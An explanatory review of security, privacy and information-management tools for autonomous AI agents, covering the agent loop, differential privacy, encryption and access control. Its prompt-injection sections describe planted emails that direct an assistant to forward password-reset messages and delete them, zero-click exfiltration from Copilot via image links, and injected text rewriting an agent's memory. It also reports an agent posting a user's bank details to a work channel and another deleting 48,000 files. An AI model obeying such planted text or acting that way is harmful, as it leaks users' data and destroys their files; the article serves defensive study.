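# Security, information management and privacy tools for reducing the risks of autonomous AI systems

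## The tools, the risks and where the data sits

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, with little human supervision. People give agents access to their mail, files, passwords and sometimes bank accounts, because agents can do very little without it. Security, information management and privacy tools limit the harm when an agent leaks, misuses or destroys what it was given. Some are mathematical, such as differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Others are ordinary engineering, such as passwords, permissions and confined environments, or office procedures, such as a rule to delete logs after thirty days.

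*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines security as the techniques that control who may use or modify a computer or the information in it. It defines privacy as the ability of a person or organisation to decide whether, when and to whom their information is released. Information management is broader and covers what data an organisation collects, where the data is kept, who is responsible for it and when it is deleted.

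These aims can conflict. Security staff want detailed logs so that they can catch fraud and reconstruct a break-in, but the logs also hold personal data that a thief could steal. In *Google's Approach to Protecting Privacy in the Age of AI*, Amin, Critides and colleagues suggest keeping such logs only briefly. This limits how much data a breach can expose, but also how far back an investigator can look. Even a secure system, with every user properly identified and no intruders, can send a medical letter to the wrong colleague.

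Security and privacy were concerns in AI research before today's agents existed. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which followed a 2015 conference on the future of AI, listed privacy among the legal and ethical questions and security among the technical ones. A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, put software containment, hardware containment and tripwires under security.

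### The agent loop

Unlike a chatbot, which answers once, an agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the machine and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command and reporting the output. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

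An agent's final message is a poor guide to what the agent did before sending it. In Bolin's example, the message is a one-line note about a new file, while the main output is whatever the agent has written or changed on the machine.

A filter on a chatbot's answers covers most of the data it could leak. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, explains why that filter isn't enough for an agent. An agent draws on databases, documents, outside services and its own memory, and each exposes data in its own way. Sensitive material passes through queries, tool arguments and scratch notes before there is any answer to filter. Data stored in one session can surface in another user's session. The agent also acts with borrowed permissions, often broader than the task requires. It could email a whole inbox to a stranger, and the filter would miss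 this if the final answer didn't mention it. Any check is hard to tune because, according to the survey, every protective step makes the answers less useful.

### What can go wrong

The most obvious risk is leakage, where data reaches someone who should not have it. An agent can leak data in its answer or in a query to an outside service. A model can also leak information when an outsider works out from its behaviour that a particular person's record was in the training data (membership inference).

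Theft of the model is a different loss, because whoever copies the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run it without the owner's safeguards. Amin and colleagues point out that, on phones, a filter on inputs and outputs does nothing once somebody has extracted the model.

Agents also do damage without an attacker. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, gave an agent read-only access to his personal bank accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses to a channel called "Exec-team" in his company's Slack. It could reach that channel because Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents and all of them shared the same connections.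 Read-only access to the accounts did not prevent the leak, because the agent only had to read the data to be able to post it elsewhere. Speed makes such mistakes worse because it leaves a person almost no time to notice and intervene. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a case in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

Mac's agent misused its permissions by accident, but an attacker can cause the same misuse deliberately through prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads so that it acts for the attacker instead of its user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term after SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens (small units of text) and cannot reliably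 separate instructions by their source. His example is an email containing a polite request that an assistant forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this fault "attribution confusion", as when a hostile order to forward all files sits in the same context as the user's request to summarise the inbox.

Prompts carry some marking. Bolin writes that messages in OpenAI's interface have a role, from system at the top to assistant at the bottom, which indicates how much weight their content should have. But the model itself has to apply that weighting, so the marking fails whenever the model applies it wrongly.

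Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An ordinary mail tool supplies all three because the inbox holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and the tool can send email. Stolen text can also leave in a request to load an image, as part of the image's web address.

Researchers at Cato AI Labs found three attacks of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot and named them ReLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacker's email sat unopened in the inbox until the user made a legitimate request and Copilot retrieved it. The attacks then extracted work data through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft had patched all three routes by 15 November 2026. *ASTELD* (2026), which examines the personal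 assistant OpenClaw, reports that a planted instruction can rewrite the assistant's memory files and so survive a restart.

Willison recommends avoiding the combination altogether. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, supports his diagnosis, describing the weakness as structural and arguing that better-worded instructions alone cannot remove it. But an assistant that reads and answers incoming mail meets all three conditions by design, so its maker would have to drop a function or split the assistant into parts that never meet all three. As evidence, Willison has collected dozens of attacks, many of them on well-known products, which show that attackers can exploit the combination but not how often they succeed.

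### Where one assistant's data sits

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to find an evening next week for dinner with her sister and send the invitation. The assistant can read her mail and her calendar, which shows an appointment at an oncology clinic on Tuesday at five.

That appointment isn't in any training set when she makes the request, but it may end up in one. Amin and colleagues describe how feedback on a model's answers can be used for fine-tuning, a further round of training on more specific data, and how a free-text comment may contain anything the user typed. Many providers keep prompts separate from training data by default. If a later model is trained on her comment, some of its content can remain in the model weights. Researchers call it memorisation when suitable prompts make a model produce a near copy of a training example. Removing one person's data from a finished model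 is hard because the weights hold no literal copy that an engineer could find and erase.

The appointment certainly appears in the prompts and tool results. When the assistant calls the calendar tool, the harness appends the full result to the prompt, including the clinic, although the task needs only the fact that Tuesday evening is taken. Every later step sends the entry again because each new prompt contains the old one. According to Bolin, Codex deliberately resends the whole conversation so that OpenAI's servers don't have to store it between requests and customers can opt for zero data retention. This makes total traffic grow with the square of the conversation's length.

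The assistant may also save a note about the clinic to its memory so it can plan better next month. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that memory lasts across sessions and that an agent can write to it while working, so it holds private facts and gives an attacker a place to leave instructions for later. None of the controls in their survey deletes or revokes what an agent has already written to memory.

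Logs are the last place the data can sit, and the easiest to forget. The harness, the calendar service and the model provider may each keep a record of the tool call, and so may the woman's employer if she uses a work account. Anyone who can open those records can read about the clinic, even if the invitation never mentions it.

Amin and colleagues sort privacy tools by stage, from preparing data through training to deployment, while Lahjouji and Colaco concentrate on mechanisms that act as an agent runs. Matched to the five places, the main tools line up roughly like this:

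| Tool | What it does | Places it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Keeps out personal data that the purpose does not require | All five |
| Scrubbing | Removes identifiers or makes details less specific | Training sets; prompts and tool results |
| Differential privacy | Limits how much one person's data can change an output | Training sets; model weights |
| Machine unlearning | Makes a trained model behave as if training had left certain data out | Model weights |
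| Homomorphic encryption | Allows computation on data without decrypting it | Training sets; prompts and tool results |
| Trusted execution environment | Aims to hide code and data even from the machine's operator | Training sets; model weights; prompts and tool results |
| Access control | Decides who may perform which operation on which resource | All five, up to the moment of access |
| Information-flow control | Labels data and blocks flows that the labels forbid | Prompts and tool results; memory |
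| Sandbox | Restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach | Prompts and tool results |
| Retention rules | Set a date for deletion | Training sets; logs; memory in principle |
| Audits | Compare what an agent did with what the rules allow | None directly; they expose misuse afterwards |

A security tool can cover less than its name suggests. For example, the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools the user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, have to enforce their own limits.

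The tools also differ widely in the resources they need. Amin and colleagues include computing power, network traffic and engineering time, and warn that fully homomorphic encryption needs immense computing power. They object to comparing these resources with those used by a product with no privacy protection, because no company could responsibly release one. That position is reasonable for a product's owner, but an outsider would need that baseline to work out how many extra resources the protection uses.

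### Deciding what an agent may have and share

Least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job needs. Their main reason for the principle was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it suits agents well. When fewer programs hold a permission, there are also fewer to examine after it is misused. The dinner task needs only one week of free and busy hours and the right to send one invitation, so the agent should not get access to years of mail or the power to delete anything.

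Nobody can list in advance exactly which permissions an agent will need, because its task arrives in ordinary language, often while it is already running. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a compromise in which a user always allows the agent to read the calendar but must approve each invitation. Anthropic concedes that when a task takes dozens of actions, people sometimes stop paying attention to the requests, so its coding agent has a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start. An agent with only the permissions it needs may still be able to do harm, since an assistant that must read and send mail can leak the mail it reads.

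Data minimisation applies the same restraint to information by collecting, using and keeping no more personal data than a stated purpose requires. A calendar tool that follows it would return "busy from five to seven" without mentioning the clinic. Data that never enters the prompt cannot leak from the prompt, the memory or the agent's logs. However, the assistant's judgement is worse because it cannot tell a hospital visit from a gym class that the woman would gladly move.

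Neither principle settles whether a particular disclosure is right. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it comes from. Her *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes each flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality. Judging a flow requires specifying all five. It may be proper for the assistant to tell the sister, in confidence, that Tuesday is a clinic day, but telling the woman's manager would break workplace norms. In Mac's case, too, the problem was the recipient.

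Nissenbaum expressly rejects equating privacy with secrecy or data minimisation. It may be proper to send a specialist a full medical record, even if a single word of it may be too much to tell an employer. Her view matches how people talk about privacy better than a count of disclosed fields does, but it is hard to program because norms may be implicit and they vary over time and between cultures. The calendar also does not show whether the woman has told her sister about the illness.

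### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. In the general form given by Russell and colleagues, it shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. The system can still behave badly if an assumption is false in the real world or the requirement was the wrong one. *Trident* (2026), a design for protecting agents from prompt injection, offers guarantees only about the reference monitor, the component that checks tool calls against a policy. These guarantees hold whatever the AI model does, but they assume that the attacker cannot alter the monitor, the policies or the tools. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in 1975 that proving a system prevents all unauthorised use requires showing that every possible threat has been anticipated.

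Experiments measure rates under conditions that the experimenters chose. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that no rigorous standard test existed for comparing agents' resistance to prompt injection, and that companies used their own methods without independent verification. Lahjouji and Colaco write that each existing benchmark tests mainly one kind of data store. A system could pass a database test, an injection test and a memory test and still leak a value that it reads from the database, writes to memory and later forwards to another agent. A high score also gives less assurance against an attacker who can rephrase and try again, and Willison calls stopping 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security.

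Anthropic measured its agent in real use and found that it checked in roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupted only slightly more often. These data come from one company's users and don't show whether the agent paused at the right moments.

An incident report shows that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, and a good one explains how. ReLeak got past a documented sandbox block on outbound traffic, which is enough to refute a claim that the block always works. Incident reports provide little evidence of how often failures happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported. They also need careful reading. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) appeared under a headline about a campaign to steal data from victims, whereas AIAIAI.FYI relayed the researchers' statement that they knew of no real attacks.

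Surveys of organisations show how common a practice is among those who answer, as far as they know and are willing to admit. Heaton describes employees who connect an assistant to their work email by clicking "Allow", without going through the IT department. When that department answers a survey about the agents in use, it will leave those assistants out.

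## Mathematical guarantees for training data and computation

Mathematical privacy tools are backed by proofs rather than test scores, but each proof covers only one stage of data handling. Differential privacy applies to published results, such as a trained model, and encrypted computation applies to data while a machine is processing it. Most of the encryption also relies on assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard, and in November and December 2026 AI companies reported that their models had weakened some of those assumptions.

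### Differential privacy

Suppose an employer wants to know how many of its 1,000 employees have pasted confidential files into a chatbot. Few would admit it, so each employee tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

An employee who has done it says "yes" with probability 3/4, because the first coin toss leads them to answer truthfully half the time and the second leads them to say "yes" in half of the remaining cases. An employee who hasn't done it says "yes" with probability 1/4, so a "yes" doesn't prove that an employee has done it.

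The employer can still estimate the total. If the true share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 400 "yes" answers out of 1,000 point to a true share of 30%. But the margin of error is about twice that of a survey in which everybody told the truth, and the employer would need about four and a half times as many employees to make up the difference.

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the idea behind such surveys in 1965. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors published a general definition that covers them. A randomised procedure M is differentially private with loss epsilon (ε) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

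Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. No output may be more than e^ε times as likely with one version of a person's data as with another. In the coin survey, the largest ratio is 3/4 to 1/4, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. If ε were zero, the output would not depend on anyone's data, so it would be useless.

The same limit applies to totals. A clinic can publish its patient count with added random noise of typical size 1/ε, since one patient changes the count by at most one. The published figure is typically off by about one patient when ε is 1, and by about ten when ε is 0.1.

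Epsilon is easier to judge as a limit on what an attacker can learn. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the attacker's odds that a certain record was in the data by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts out thinking it equally likely that the record was or wasn't there can therefore become at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) certain. This holds even if the attacker already knows every other record. The limit is lower for an attacker who starts with a suspicion of 1%, as the table shows.

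| Epsilon | Highest certainty from even odds | Highest certainty from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| ln 3 (coin survey) | 75% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

An epsilon of 8 therefore provides almost no formal guarantee. The cap describes the worst case, and real attacks on a model trained at that setting may fall far short of it, but the evidence for that comes from experiments rather than the proof.

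Privacy losses add up when the survey is repeated. If the employer runs it again next month with new coin flips, a guilty employee is nine times as likely as an innocent one to answer "yes" both times. The loss from two "yes" answers is 2 ln 3, and an attacker who began at even odds becomes 90% sure that the employee is guilty. After three "yes" answers, the attacker is 96% sure. With enough repetitions, the coins no longer protect anyone. However, publishing the same noisy answer again or doing further calculations on it adds no privacy loss.

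Adding the epsilons gives a safe but pessimistic bound, because the noise in many releases rarely all falls in the attacker's favour. A tighter rule allows a small probability, delta (δ), that the loss exceeds the stated epsilon, which adds "+ δ" to the right-hand side of the formula. For 100 releases at an epsilon of 0.1 each, addition gives a total of 10, and the tighter rule gives about 5.9 with a delta of one in 100,000. Delta has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people. Otherwise, a procedure that published each person's full record with probability delta would count as private. With a million people and a delta of one in a million, that procedure would expose one person on average.

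### Training a model privately

A model learns in many small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that indicates how to change that weight to reduce the model's error. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and leave a clear trace in the weights. In 2016 Google researchers published what became the standard private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). One step goes like this:

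1. The program draws a random batch, so that any given example has only a small chance of taking part.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) is short enough to stay as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and then adds bell-curve noise to every number in the sum. The spread of the noise is a fixed multiple of C.
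5. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights.
6. It adds the step's privacy loss to a running total. Training ends when the total reaches the budget that the developer set.

Clipping ensures that a single example can move the sum of gradients by at most C, so noise of about that size hides whether the example was used. Without clipping, an example could move the sum by any amount, and there would be no way to tell how much noise is enough. The noise doesn't grow with the batch, so averaging over 10,000 examples instead of 100 leaves a hundredth as much noise in the result. Private training therefore works best with very large batches and datasets.

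Computing a separate gradient for each example also takes more memory and time than ordinary training. Clipping weakens the influence of rare examples most. This is the purpose of the method, but it means that the model learns less about whatever only a few people wrote. Measuring how much this reduces accuracy requires experiments.

The guarantee covers the trained weights and everything later computed from them, so an attacker can query the model, or an agent built on it, any number of times without exceeding the bound. Further training on the same data does use more of the privacy budget. This applies when a developer trains fifty versions with different settings and releases only the best one, and when a developer trains a new model on the same records a year later.

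### Whose data the guarantee covers

The definition refers to one person's data, but a training program works with records, so the developer has to decide what counts as a record. It can be a single example or everything that one person contributed. For a language model, an example is usually a fixed-length sequence of text, and one long email exchange can fill several sequences.

If a developer protects single sequences at an epsilon of 1 and a woman's appointment at an oncology clinic appears in three of them, the privacy loss for the appointment is 3, and the attacker's highest certainty rises from 73% to 95%. To protect her as a person, the training program has to group all her text, clip the group's combined contribution and add noise on that scale. This requires identifying which text is hers, which is feasible for an app with user accounts but close to impossible for text collected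 from the web.

Even then, her sister or a friend in a group chat may have written about the appointment, and those are other people's records. Differential privacy lets a model learn a fact that appears in many people's data, because otherwise the model could not learn anything. A password that fifty employees quote in their emails can count as such a fact, so the developer has to remove it before training.

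The guarantee also does not prevent conclusions about people who were never in the data. A model can learn from other patients' data that visits to such a clinic usually mean cancer, and then infer from the woman's calendar that she has it.

### Federated learning and secure aggregation

DP-SGD protects people from those who receive the model, but the company that trains it still holds the raw data. Federated learning leaves the data where it is. A server sends the current model to many phones, and each phone trains it briefly on its own text. The phones send back only the resulting changes to the weights, which the server averages before starting the next round. According to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the US Congress's audit agency, many companies use this approach for predictive text.

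A phone's update can still reveal what was on the phone. If the update strongly raises the probability of a rare surname, the phone's owner has probably typed that surname. Secure aggregation hides individual updates by revealing only their sum to the server.

Suppose three phones, Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's, hold the values 4, 7 and 1. Real updates have millions of numbers, and the same method applies to each. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. The masks are 20 for Ana and Ben, 35 for Ana and Chloe, and 12 for Ben and Chloe.

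- Ana's phone sends 4 + 20 + 35 = 59.
- Ben's phone sends 7 − 20 + 12 = −1, which is 99 modulo 100.
- Chloe's phone sends 1 − 35 − 12 = −46, which is 54 modulo 100.

The server adds 59, 99 and 54 to get 212, or 12 modulo 100. This equals 4 + 7 + 1 because the masks cancel. Each message on its own could stand for any value from 0 to 99.

If Chloe's phone loses its connection before it sends anything, her masks do not cancel and the server gets 58 instead of 11. In practical versions, each phone gives the others fragments of its secrets beforehand, so the remaining phones can help the server remove the leftover masks.

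The sum can reveal an individual's value. If Ana and Ben tell the server their values, the server can subtract them from the sum to get Chloe's. The usual remedy is to include many phones in each round and add differentially private noise to the total. Sabotage is harder to address, because the server cannot look at individual updates and so cannot easily tell when a phone sends one meant to corrupt the model. A company that wants to check for sabotage has to give up some of the privacy or add proofs that each hidden update stays within set limits.

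### Computing on data nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption goes further and allows calculations on encrypted data. A toy version shows how this works. The secret key is 101. To encrypt a bit (0 or 1), the user takes a random multiple of 101, adds a small even number as noise, and adds the bit. A 1 might become 7 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 714, and a 0 might become 4 × 101 + 4 + 0 = 408. To decrypt, the user divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. The remainders here are 7 and 4, so the decrypted bits are 1 and 0.

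A server without the key can add the two ciphertexts to get 1,122. The remainder on division by 101 is 11, which is odd and so encodes 1, the sum of 1 and 0. The server can also multiply the ciphertexts to get 291,312. The remainder is then 28, which is even and so encodes 0, the product of 1 and 0. Any computation can be built from additions and multiplications of bits, so in principle the server could run a whole language model without being able to decrypt the question or the answer.

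In practice, noise limits how much the server can compute. It grew from 7 and 4 to 11 with the addition and to 28 with the multiplication. If the server multiplies by 714 once more, the noise reaches 196, which is more than 101. The remainder after division by 101 is then 95, an odd number, so the user decrypts a 1 where the right answer is 0. Craig Gentry showed in 2009 that a server can reduce the noise without learning the data by running the decryption procedure in encrypted form. This step, called bootstrapping, makes computations of any length possible, but it is slow. Language models need long chains of multiplications. They also need functions that are neither sums nor products, which engineers must approximate.

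According to GAO, analysing homomorphically encrypted data can take up to a million times as long as analysing unencrypted data. At that rate, a reply that normally takes one second would take about eleven and a half days. The figure is an upper limit for data analysis in general, not a measurement of a language model, so it gives only a rough idea of how slowly an encrypted assistant would run.

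Secure multiparty computation avoids much of this work by dividing the data among several computers. A clinic with 42 patients can split the number into three random-looking shares, say 17, 90 and 35, which add up to 42 modulo 100, and give one to each of three servers. A second clinic, with 13 patients, splits its number into 60, 71 and 82. Each server adds its two shares modulo 100, which gives 77, 61 and 17. These add up to 55 modulo 100, the correct total, although no server received either clinic's number.

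The servers can do additions without communicating, but for each multiplication they have to exchange messages or use material prepared in advance, so the delay comes largely from the network. PUMA, a 2023 system that divides the work among three servers, took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a small language model. An ordinary graphics processor produces dozens of tokens a second with the same model, so PUMA was roughly ten thousand times slower. Newer systems have probably improved on this.

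The protection ends if the servers pool their shares, so different organisations should run them. This arrangement is natural for some purposes, such as GAO's examples of banks that look for fraud across borders and researchers who study genetic data together. A company that serves one AI assistant from its own data centre has no such partners and may prefer trusted execution environments, which are much faster but require trust in a chip and its manufacturer.

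GAO considers most of these techniques mature, but it lists obstacles to using them, such as a shortage of people who can deploy them and a lack of federal guidance on when to use each one.

### Where the proofs stop and the agent begins

Suppose a provider trained the model behind the woman's dinner assistant with a small epsilon, collected improvements from phones by secure aggregation and runs the model on encrypted prompts. The assistant then emails her manager that she can't stay late on Tuesday because she has to go to the oncology clinic. All the proofs still hold, because they limit what outsiders can learn from the weights, the updates and the ciphertexts, but they don't cover what the assistant writes in its emails.

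Prompt injection works just as well under encryption. If the woman's inbox contains a hostile instruction, the server processes it and returns an encrypted result, which she or software acting for her decrypts and carries out. Encryption may even help the attacker, because a provider that cannot read the prompts cannot search them for planted instructions.

An agent also has to decrypt some data to use outside services. The sister's mail service needs a readable address and a restaurant needs a readable name, so at each tool call somebody has to decide what to decrypt and for whom. Homomorphic encryption suits a narrow calculation with a private answer, such as a risk score, better than an assistant that deals with a dozen outside services. Whether a disclosure is right depends on the recipient and the setting, as Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds, and none of these formulas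 includes a term for either.

### Assumptions about hard problems

Differential privacy would protect data even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Someone who knows only a noisy total cannot work out the noise and remove it, provided the noise is truly random. (Software usually generates the noise with a cryptographic program, so in practice the protection also relies a little on cryptography.) The clinics' secret shares are equally secure, since any two of the three are compatible with every possible number of patients. But an attacker with enough computing power could break homomorphic encryption and the usual forms of secure aggregation, so their security depends on how much computing power that would take.

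Most homomorphic encryption relies on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which Smart (2024), in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, describes as a noisy version of linear algebra. An attacker gets a table of numbers A and a list of results

y = A·s + e (mod q)

and has to find the secret list s. Without e, a list of small random errors, this would be a matter of solving simultaneous equations. With the errors it appears to be very hard, even for quantum computers. Cryptographers also describe it as a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

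A table with 1,024 rows and columns holds about a million numbers, which makes encryption slow. Practical systems therefore use structured lattices, in which a single row of 1,024 numbers determines a whole block of the table. The length of that row is the degree, n, and the number of blocks along each side of the table is the rank, k. This structure saves a lot of space and time, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

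The US standards agency NIST chose structured lattices for ML-KEM, which sets up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both are post-quantum methods, meant to replace those that a large quantum computer could break.

### The lattice results of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that one of its models had found. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured versions of LWE in quasi-polynomial time. For a fixed rank, its running time grows roughly as n to the power of log n, much more slowly than the exponential growth cryptographers had counted on. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack to NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

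Before the paper was out, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the two main structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", but added that current encryption was in no imminent danger. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later update that softened this verdict. The computation required also rises exponentially with a power of the rank, so the effect on real systems may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce that growth.

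CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the most careful early estimate. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of cryptographers, and Anthropic had shown several of them the results two weeks earlier. The panel found that the new attack needs far more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best known attacks. It would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. Cryptographers usually consider a system secure if breaking it takes more than 2^128 ordinary operations.

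The attack's advantage grows with the degree n, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising the rank. Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the standardised schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, while the attack needs vastly larger degrees.

Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG nevertheless expects the attack on structured lattices to improve soon. It advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest practical security level, and combine schemes based on different mathematics. Tsai quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic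 said its "long-term confidence" in the two standards had fallen.

On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up their transition, starting with high-risk systems. This fits with CIRG's assessment, since breaking the older methods would take a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires.

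Other attacks use ordinary computers. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. CIRG mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that follow from this, but they have no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind the refutation tries every possibility on any problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from Smart, derives such an attack for secrets consisting of zeros and ones. It presents the attack as a derivation for mathematicians to check, not as a practical threat.

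### The joint statement of 5 December 2026

The lattice papers were less urgent than an announcement by US security agencies on 2 December. The agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, which they did not consider "an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) at the same time told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately.

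Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and so have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They have moved their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

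Outsiders can only guess which methods are weak. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concluded from the wording of the NSA's advice, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common way for two computers to agree on a secret key, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Neither company has confirmed this.

If the inference is right, it matters for secure aggregation, because phones commonly use such curves to agree on their masks. A server that stored the public messages and the masked updates could then recompute the masks and read each phone's update. Developers can protect future rounds by switching to ML-KEM, but they cannot protect updates that phones have already sent.

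### Whether homomorphic encryption is affected

No published assessment appears to settle whether the lattice attack weakens homomorphic encryption. CIRG estimates the resources needed to attack only NIST's standards and leaves open whether improvements will threaten "other practical structured-lattice systems", which describes most homomorphic encryption. The joint statement of 5 December expresses confidence only in the NIST standards.

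Homomorphic encryption may be more exposed than the standards. Its most efficient versions use structured lattices, often of the same family that the attack targets, and some need a very large degree. According to Smart's 2024 note, the degree is typically 2^15 or 2^16 for BGV, a leading scheme, which is at least 128 times ML-KEM's degree of 256. BGV also needs a modulus q of around 2^1024, compared with 3,329 for ML-KEM, to leave room for the noise to grow. Ryan lists the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank among the values that largely determine whether an attack succeeds.

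An episode in 2024 suggests that an attack on LWE could break one type of homomorphic encryption without breaking another type or the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. In April of that year, Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm for LWE that would have been much faster than any known before. Smart found that the conditions it required did not hold for the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA, or for TFHE, a homomorphic scheme with a dimension below 2^11, but did hold for BGV, another homomorphic scheme. Other researchers found an error in Chen's algorithm within about a week.

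The growth formula alone is not enough to assess the 2026 attack. With n = 256, n to the power of log n is only 2^64, but according to CIRG, the actual computation required for the smallest version of ML-KEM is far above 2^1000. The formula leaves out factors that evidently dominate at this size. For a BGV degree of 2^15 it gives 2^225, which is equally uninformative until someone calculates the full computation required using BGV's own rank, modulus and errors.

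The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody currently has, so homomorphic encryption still keeps data secret. But data that must stay secret for decades may be at risk. For example, a provider that computes on encrypted medical records could keep a copy of the ciphertexts and try to decrypt them when algorithms and machines improve. Users with such data could use homomorphic encryption based on unstructured lattices, which Anthropic's results do not break, but it would be even slower.

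## Formal limits on what an agent can read, send and do

Unlike differential privacy and encryption, access control and information-flow control can limit what an assistant writes in an email, because they act when an agent opens a file, sends a message or makes a payment. Some of these controls also come with proofs, but the proofs cover only the software around the model, since nobody knows how to prove what a large language model will do with a given email.

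### Permissions for a program that chooses its own requests

The oldest form of access control is a table called the access matrix, with a row for every user or program and a column for every resource. Each cell lists the permitted operations. The dinner assistant's row would have "read" under the calendar, "send" under the mailbox and nothing under the bank account.

A large company cannot fill in such a table by hand. Role-based access control, which dates from 1992, attaches permissions to a job, such as payroll clerk, and then assigns people to jobs. Attribute-based access control grants or denies access based on circumstances such as the time, the device and the sensitivity of the file. OAuth, a web standard, lets users give an app a token for a specific purpose, such as reading a calendar, without sharing their password.

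According to *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026), these systems all assume that trusted code determines in advance which requests will be made. A payroll program asks for salary records because a programmer wrote that request into its code, where somebody could review it. But an agent composes its requests while it runs, partly from text that strangers may have written.

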